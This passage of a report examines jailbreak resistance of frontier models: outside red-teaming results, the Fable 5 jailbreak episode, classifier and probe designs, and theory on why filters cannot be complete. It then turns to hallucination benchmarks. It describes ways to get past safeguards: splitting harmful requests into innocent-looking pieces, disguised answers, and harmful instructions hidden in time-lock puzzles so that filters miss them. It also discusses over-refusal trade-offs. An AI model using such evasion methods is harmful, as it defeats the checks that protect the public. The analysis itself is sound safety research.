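The same contrast appeared with GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July 2026, days after its general release. Before the release, the UK institute had attacked it over several rounds, and OpenAI had improved the safeguards in response to each set of findings. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and they appeared to leave the model's skill intact.

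These experts had much more help than a real attacker would. OpenAI showed them the reasoning of the model that screens answers, the exact wording of its policies, and immediate feedback on what the filters had flagged. Because of this help, and because the domains differ, their hours can't be compared directly with the seven hours in the earlier biology test. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, so the public version was probably harder to break than the versions the institute had tested. The institute still expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

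OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that require hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% normally, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the original safeguards on, an attacker could solve 10.0%. After OpenAI added further protections, that fell to 0%.

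The 0% applies to one known attack, after a repair aimed at it. The institute's results are a better guide to attacks the developer has not yet seen, and they show that even an automated search on this scale left gaps for people to find. FAR.AI's result does suggest that someone with a small budget and publicly known techniques would probably fail. GPT-5.6 Sol had therefore become hard for ordinary attackers to break, but well-informed experts could still do it.

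Safeguards were probably weaker for hacking than for biology, the other priority domain. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity ones. Security staff often need to find flaws and test whether an attack would work, so a filter strict enough to stop every criminal would also stop many defenders. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that harmful uses with fewer legitimate counterparts may be easier to block.

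Even a non-universal jailbreak can have serious consequences. Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it or Claude Mythos, a version that lacked its safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations. Anthropic could not separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were meant to prevent.

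Anthropic described the jailbreak as "narrow" and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did. The company then worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. During that period the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, reportedly over similar concerns.

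The episode is good evidence that a heavily defended model could still be broken, but poor evidence of how much time or money that takes, because the published account leaves out what Amazon spent. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it tested the model in mid-July, after Anthropic had added the new protection, so its result is little evidence of how the June version would have done.

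Anthropic and the government lacked an agreed way to judge how serious the break was. Anthropic later published a severity scale for jailbreaks that assist hacking, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It also opened a channel for reporting such jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the channel does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

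### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show a sharp improvement in one layer of protection, the model's own refusals. The table gives the share of jailbreak attempts each model refused with the public product's filters switched off.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
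| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Hacking | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The older models' scores are low partly because OpenAI had its attacking models generate prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models. In public use, GPT-5.6 Sol also had filters running, so its score does not mean that nine out of ten attacks succeeded there. GPT-5.6 Sol did not clearly improve on GPT-5.5, which fits OpenAI's account that it put most of its effort for GPT-5.6 into the surrounding filters and then turned to the model itself for Astra.

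Astra could also have learned to refuse only the kinds of attack it met in training. To check, OpenAI generated half of the test prompts with an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt during a conversation, which OpenAI had also kept out of training. In that test, a model gets credit only if it withstands every attempt. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, which is Astra's failure rate on the hacking prompts, an attacker with ten tries would get through about 59% of the time.

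An outside test showed a smaller improvement. SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, using biology requests it had sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol. The test measured refusals more than resistance to skilled attackers, and some of the answers that should have been refusals were more dangerous than others. The results suggest that some of the extra protection came with more refusals of harmless requests.

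The four private red-teaming organisations that attacked Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get past the policies and leave the model able to do the forbidden work well. Previously reported jailbreaks for hacking did not qualify either. These results are better than those for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing. It thinks any model based on deep learning will likely have some universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to discover.

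The UK institute's outside testing of AI systems goes back to November 2023, so the record of open gaps covered nearly three years when Astra was released. Jailbreak resistance therefore only just meets the time requirement for a slow domain, and only if the goal is to stop every universal jailbreak. The leading developers made rapid progress in making low-effort attacks fail.

That progress can be reversed. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had adjusted when two newer models refuse high-risk requests, after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Mowshowitz judged that the adjustment only partly made up for the decline. A developer evidently can't assume that a new model will be as resistant as the last one, and has to test each release.

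The abilities that safeguards restrict are also growing. In UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers switched off the hacking safeguards and tested the models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models found a route and completed the exercise, the institute's hardest of its kind so far. A jailbreak that preserved those abilities would be worth far more to a criminal than one that worked on a model from 2024, so needing seven hours or $14,000 to find one may deter fewer people than it once would have.

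## How safeguards against jailbreaks work, and why some way through remains

Developers combine several safeguards because each one misses some harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this "defense in depth," a term from security. Some safeguards work inside the model, others monitor it while it answers, and others review an account's past activity.

### From refusal training to bans

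In refusal training, developers give the model harmful requests and reward it for declining them. They also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that the model keeps answering those. This safeguard adds no computation when people use the model, but the same network must both follow instructions and judge them, and a jailbreak uses the model's tendency to follow instructions to override its judgment.

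Safety classifiers are separate models that assess text for safety but don't answer requests. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or hacking and pass them to a slower monitor, a language model that reasons about the content before deciding whether to block it. On Sol and Terra, the two more capable versions, other classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. If their pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check finishes. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it describes using them to find agents that overstep their instructions, not to stop jailbreaks.

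Layered safeguards help most when they fail on different inputs. In OpenAI's difficult biology test, the monitoring system caught 87.7% of dangerous requests and 89.7% of dangerous answers. If both checks had seen the same cases and failed independently, about 1.3% would have got past both, but the system as a whole missed 5.2%. For hacking, the same calculation gives 5.1%, but the system missed 19.4%. OpenAI doesn't state that both checks saw the same cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that inputs that get past one check often lead to answers that get past the other. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to reduce this overlap.

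Developers also look for patterns across a whole account. When an account triggers enough warnings, OpenAI may review it, watch it more closely, restrict what it can do or ban it. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can label each user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. These checks require stored records. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests.

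The last layer is repairing safeguards after someone finds a way through them. The classifier that Anthropic trained while Fable 5 was offline blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Constitutional classifiers

The most detailed published account of a classifier system is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The team began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the system should allow and forbid. The rules allow explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbid helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for every category. The team multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques,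 and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the rules and repeat the process.

After every word fragment, the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. It stops the answer once that probability passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more innocent users.

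Sharma and colleagues first tested a strict prototype. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively tried, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product.

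The team then built a more lenient version that needed less compute, to block help with chemical weapons. It stopped 95% of the test jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model with refusal training alone. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. These are good results, but the team tested this version only with automated attacks. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the prototype, so the study did not show that one system could withstand determined people while rarely refusing ordinary requests.

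In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit the use of separate classifiers for requests and answers. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Others had the model disguise its answer so that only someone who had seen the request could interpret it. The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request.

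These disguises also made the model less useful to an attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of hard science questions right, but under two such attacks it got 49% and 32.3%. The difference between those two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

An exchange classifier costs more to run, so the team put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final design that check is a linear probe, which calculates

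p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of the main model's activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The main model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In one worked example it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model. When the probe flags an exchange, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier checks it and the system combines the two scores. Pairing the larger classifier with the probe caught more attacks than pairing it with a second ordinary classifier, because the probe shared fewer of the larger classifier's mistakes.

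The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious weakness is an attack that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
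| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly needs less compute than the older one, adding about 1% to the compute used to run a model instead of roughly a quarter. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker. At the rate found for the third design, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, so finding only one in the final design could easily be luck. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of that improvement therefore came from something other than the new structure.

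Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours of paid attacks. The third design had passed the same kind of test, but experts outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Requests that serve both defence and attack

A classifier also needs a clear line between what it should block and what it should allow, and in computer security there often isn't one. To fix insecure code, a programmer must first find the flaw, and an attacker needs the same information. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

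| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems, developing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share |
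| Benign | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing malware, training staff | Allow, apart from errors |

A professional security tester differs from a criminal in having permission from the system's owner, which a classifier can't detect from the text. Anthropic therefore sets the classifier's threshold low enough to catch many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A narrow jailbreak may reach only the harmless requests inside the margin, and Anthropic classed the jailbreaks reported by the end of June this way.

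The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, cheating in games, solving CAPTCHAs, or general financial crime, though other classifiers block some of these. A viral post of Fable 5 helping with one of them would therefore not show that anyone had broken its cyber safeguards.

The margin was even larger in biology. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model because it judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a rewritten constitution that cut these diversions by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork now reach Fable 5. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design is still diverted, even though it includes some of the most valuable uses. Researchers developed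 the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, from toxic components of snake venom.

The same trade-off appears in the model's own refusals, according to OpenAI's figures. On one biology test, GPT-5.4 responded safely to 95.5% of dual-use requests but answered only 69.6% of harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of the harmless ones, but its safe responses to dual-use requests fell to 91.1%. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones. Better training can make models handle risky requests more safely while refusing fewer legitimate ones. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, even though Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the newer model is better at hacking.

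Both companies also offer looser settings to people whose identity and work they have checked. This supplies the missing information, but it leaves out independent researchers who can't easily prove who they are, and it gives attackers a reason to steal a trusted account.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Jailbreaks differ enormously in what they unlock, so a count of them says little about danger. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. Assessors score a jailbreak on four things:

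- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

They add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new gets a 0 regardless of its other scores.

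Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would score 0. Anthropic used similar reasoning to judge that Amazon's jailbreak added little. Several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

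That is a sensible way to judge what one jailbreak adds. But the baseline rises whenever any company releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, so a jailbreak's score can fall while the public becomes less safe. Anthropic also has an interest in low scores for its own products, although other companies can rerun its comparison.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

An attacker needs only one success. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

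1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts has p = 0.1%. Over 1,000 tries, the attacker's chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Making the safeguard ten times as reliable cuts that to about 10%, but 10,000 tries bring it back to 63%, so the improvement may make little difference to an attacker who can automate the tries.

Real attempts are not independent. A hundred variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason, so the formula can be too pessimistic. It can also be too optimistic, because attackers learn from each refusal. Once they find a technique that works, their next attempt is very likely to succeed.

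The best public figures on this are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in what an agent reads. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and come close to 100% long before the 200th, so some situations evidently resisted every attempt while others gave way quickly. Safeguards lowered the figure at 200 attempts to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed. By July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol withstood practically all known injections through connected services and 91.0% of a stronger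 set delivered through search results and other tools, up from 42.3% for GPT-5.1. Both of OpenAI's tests use known attacks, so they probably overstate how well the model would do against someone inventing new ones.

Detection and bans limit n, the number of tries an attacker gets. Suppose p, the chance that one try succeeds, is 0.1%, and a developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests. Each account then gives the attacker about a 2% chance of success, and 1,000 tries require 50 accounts. This makes the attack much harder if new accounts require a verified identity, but only slightly harder if the attacker can buy stolen ones in bulk.

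Safeguards are harder to beat when an attacker needs many successes in a row. OpenAI expects serious hacking with an agent to take dozens to hundreds of turns. Sharma and colleagues made a similar point with a simple model of a scientific process, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate their best attacker achieved across all attempts. An attacker who needs a detailed answer at each of ten steps has a 0.6¹⁰ chance, or about 0.6%, of getting them all. This again assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the others. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption, because what works at one step usually works at the next.

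### Arguments that no safeguard can be complete

Two lines of theory suggest that the remaining gaps are more than unfinished engineering. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied refusal training and similar methods. They treat a trained model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

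P is the probability the model gives to each possible text, and α is the weight of the bad part, P₋. Training makes α tiny but, they assume, never zero. A prompt changes the weights, because the model adjusts to the kind of text it has been given. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β, where β measures how different the two parts are. Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt of length

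n = (1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part, with ε setting how close "almost" is.

The logarithm matters most here because it keeps the prompt short even when α is tiny. With α = 2 in a billion, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, which are in line with the values Wolf and colleagues estimated for the Llama 2 models, the formula gives about 2.4 sentences. If better training made the bad part a million times rarer, the attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences. Refusal training may even help the attacker in one respect, since a larger β shortens the prompt. In the experiments, β was about five times as large after a model was trained on human preferences as before.

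The proof depends on treating the model as a mixture of P₋ and P₊. Nobody can separate a real model into those parts, so Wolf and colleagues used a specially trained copy to stand in for the bad part, and tested traits such as disagreeableness. Unlike being rude, helping to make a weapon takes expertise that bad behaviour alone doesn't supply. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt or the answer.

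Classifiers of that kind are the subject of the other argument. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can be complete. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a fixed amount of computation. A standard version requires the solver to calculate

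r^(2^t) mod N

by squaring a number t times in a row. N is the product of two large primes. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut, but everyone else has to do all t steps, and extra computers don't help.

In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to do the t steps needed to solve the puzzle, so it recovers the instruction and follows it. Any filter that runs for fewer than t steps can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

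This result rests on three assumptions: time-lock puzzles are secure, the filter is much weaker than the model, and the model is built to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography often looked artificial until someone exploited them, as when a thief used one to steal over $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016. They justify assuming a weaker filter by arguing that a company with a trustworthy filter as capable as its model could use the filter instead of the model.

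Ball and colleagues also proved a limit for output filters, even ones with more computing power than the model. This limit applies only when the harm itself is hard to recognise, as with a long business plan that quietly discriminates against some customers. Instructions for a weapon are usually easier to recognise, so this result is less relevant to the main aim of today's classifiers. Both results concern filters that can't see inside the model, so they don't directly apply to a linear probe, which reads the model's activations. But a probe isn't guaranteed to catch everything either.

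Neither argument shows how hard it is to find a way through a particular product. Like OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't expect to make any model fully robust, and it aims to make serious jailbreaks require a lot of resources and to find them before criminals do. The theory is compatible with that strategy, because better training lengthens the required prompt in Wolf and colleagues' formula, if only slowly, and the attacker in Ball and colleagues' proof needs a model that cooperates.

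Making jailbreaks more expensive may send a criminal to a less protected model, but it is less effective against a government. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and any of them could pay for far more expert time than the published tests have used.

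## False answers about obscure facts: the measured record

Hallucinations, unlike jailbreaks, need no attacker. A model asked for the birth date of a little-known painter may reply with a precise date that is wrong. Developers have treated such errors as a priority since at least March 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points above its predecessor on an internal test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (October 2024) called producing factually correct answers "an open problem" and introduced a public test of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) named reducing factual hallucinations as one focus of that model's training, which addressed both its use of web search and its accuracy when it relies on memory alone.

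None of these statements quantifies the investment, whereas OpenAI counted GPU hours for jailbreaks. The results are better documented. Several tests turned search off, so the model had to recall each fact from training.

### SimpleQA and its replacement

SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. OpenAI hired people to find facts on the web and write questions about them. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third person answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, and 5.6% of those answers differed from the agreed ones. OpenAI traced half of those differences to faults in the questions, and so estimates that about 3% of the test is wrong.

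A language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect, however tentative the wording.

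OpenAI included most questions only after GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 had answered them falsely. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how often people get false answers in everyday use, but they allow comparisons between later models.

OpenAI also used the test to measure how well models' confidence matched their accuracy. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, models were more accurate at higher confidence, but the percentages were consistently too high. Asking each model the same question 100 times and counting how often it gave the same answer was a better guide to accuracy. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the share of attempts that gave a particular answer roughly matched the chance that the answer was right.

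The test had faults beyond its 3% error rate. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test included 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and that nearly a third of all its questions asked for a date. The Google team cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled another, balanced the topics, and dropped questions on which sources conflicted. They also removed hundreds whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their pages. For numerical answers they set an acceptable range, so 8,333 United Nations volunteers now counts as correct where the reference figure is 8,282.

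Cleaning made the test easier, so the team discarded questions that three leading models all answered correctly. Average scores barely changed from the original version. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best on both versions and got 55.3% of the new one right, compared with 50.9% for GPT-5 and 34.4% for GPT-4o. Bad questions were evidently not the main reason for the low scores on the original.

The official score on both versions is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those the model attempted. If c is the share correct and t the share attempted, this simplifies to

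F = 2c / (1 + t)

Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 19.2% of the total right, for an F-score of 28.3%. GPT-5 scored 52.3%, yet both models were right about 54% of the time when they answered. F partly measures willingness to guess, because a guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right exceeds F/2, or about one in four for GPT-5.

In Epoch AI's own run of *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 at first declined to answer 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has pushed models to guess by telling them that wrong answers carry no penalty. The models it retested went from declining 15% of questions on average to under 1%, so its scores now measure only recall.

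### GPT-5 and the models before it

The shares of right, wrong and declined answers are all needed to tell whether a model knows more or guesses less. OpenAI published the right and wrong shares for SimpleQA without web search, and subtracting both from 100% gives the declined share.

| Model | Released | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
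| GPT-5-thinking | August 2025 | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | August 2025 | 22% | 26% | 52% |

GPT-5-thinking gave fewer wrong answers than o3, but it got only one more question in a hundred right. Nearly all of the drop in wrong answers came from declining to answer. This is far clearer in the smaller models. GPT-5-thinking-mini got slightly fewer questions right than o4-mini, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers because it declined about half of the questions.

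If o4-mini had declined 52% of the questions at random, its share of right answers would have halved to about 12%. GPT-5-thinking-mini still answered 22% correctly, so it must mostly have declined questions it would have got wrong. OpenAI had therefore shown by August 2025 that a small model could avoid most false answers while losing few correct ones. The larger model still answered 95% of the time.

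False answers had increased a few months earlier. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported results on PersonQA, an internal test of public facts about people. The older o1 had answered 16% of the questions wrongly, compared with 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%, which implies that o1 declined about 37% of the questions and o3 about 8%. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 made more claims, both true and false.

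The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published four months later, gives o4-mini a false-answer rate of 36.1% on PersonQA, with the same share of right answers. OpenAI warns that it tests the latest versions of older models, so their scores can differ from those at launch.

GPT-5 looks much better on longer answers. On a sample of real ChatGPT prompts with search available, GPT-5-thinking's share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's. OpenAI also tested short biographies of notable people with search switched off, and reported that 24.2% of o3's claims were false, compared with 3.7% of GPT-5-thinking's. But GPT-4o's rate was below 7%, so much of that gain only reversed the previous spring's increase. The web also documents notable people well. On SimpleQA's obscure facts, moving from o3 to GPT-5-thinking reduced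 wrong answers only from 46% to 40%.

### Two figures called a hallucination rate

A newer test treats declining as a separate skill. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Each right answer earns one point, each wrong answer loses one, and declining earns nothing. The AA-Omniscience index is the result on a scale from −100 to 100:

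index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A model that guesses at every question and gets half of them right scores 0, the same as one that declines everything.

The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly answered + declined)

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model didn't answer correctly. For SimpleQA, OpenAI uses the same term for wrong answers as a share of all questions. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and declines 10. Its rate is 40% (40 of 100) under OpenAI's method and 80% (40 of 50) under Artificial Analysis' method. The table adds two ways that model might improve.

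| | Right | Wrong | Declined | OpenAI's rate | Artificial Analysis' rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 80% | 10 |
| Knows more, guesses as before | 70 | 24 | 6 | 24% | 80% | 46 |
| Knows the same, guesses less | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 20% | 40 |

Artificial Analysis' rate isolates a model's tendency to guess, because learning more facts does not change the rate. A rate of 80% means that the model gave false answers to 80% of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that 80% of all its answers were false. By the same method, GPT-5-thinking's rate on SimpleQA would be 89% and GPT-5-thinking-mini's 33%.

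A low rate of false answers is also not evidence of knowledge. For a time in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis, at 1%.

### Scores from late 2025 to autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test launched in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13, and only four of 40 models had positive scores, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The table lists the leading models since then. Because the index is the difference between right and wrong answers, one can work out each model's share of wrong answers.

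| Model | Date of score | Index | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 13 | 56% | about 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 33 | 55% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Summer 2026 | 43 | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 43 | 67% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, revised test | Autumn 2026 | 46 | 68% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, revised test | Autumn 2026 | 54 | about 59% | about 5% |

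Google's first large gain owed nothing to better recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about as many questions right as Gemini 3 Pro, and its index rose by 20 points because it gave far fewer wrong answers. (The 56% for Gemini 3 Pro comes from a later version of the ranking than its index, so its share of wrong answers is approximate.)

Anthropic's gain came from more right answers. Claude Fable 5's share of right answers was ten percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, with the same share wrong. Its successor, Fable 5.1, guessed more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the newer model's share of right answers rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, which left the index unchanged.

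In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the revised test, so only scores within one version are strictly comparable. The company had also replaced the grading model in August, which affected comparability less (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Developers could have trained on the public questions, but there is little sign that this raised their scores. Across 86 models, the average index was 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones.

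On the revised test, Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and an index of 54. These two figures imply the shares in the table. It leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer. For every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more correct answers than Carbon, but also roughly 17 more false ones. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4%, but it isn't among the top three on the index, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right.

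Guessing therefore changed fastest. Less than a year before, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* had reported a hallucination rate of 91% for one of Google's cheaper models. The change depended on the developer, and Fable 5.1 moved the other way. Recall improved more steadily. The highest share of right answers was 56% early in the year and 57% when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first, then jumped with Fable 5. The best model still fails to answer about a third of the questions correctly.

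Whether the domain remains slow depends on which of the two goals is used to judge it. A 5% share of false answers on deliberately difficult questions is close to what developers had been promising since 2023, although results from one family of models on one test are weak evidence. No model released before GPT-6.2 Astra has combined that low share with Fable 5.1's recall.

### Invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones

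Testing AI models on rare facts at a large scale is difficult because somebody has to know the right answers. Invented concepts avoid this problem because any description of them is false. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made more than 62,000 such concepts by recombining parts of real names, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", for example. They searched for each one in a collection of more than three billion documents and discarded any that appeared there.

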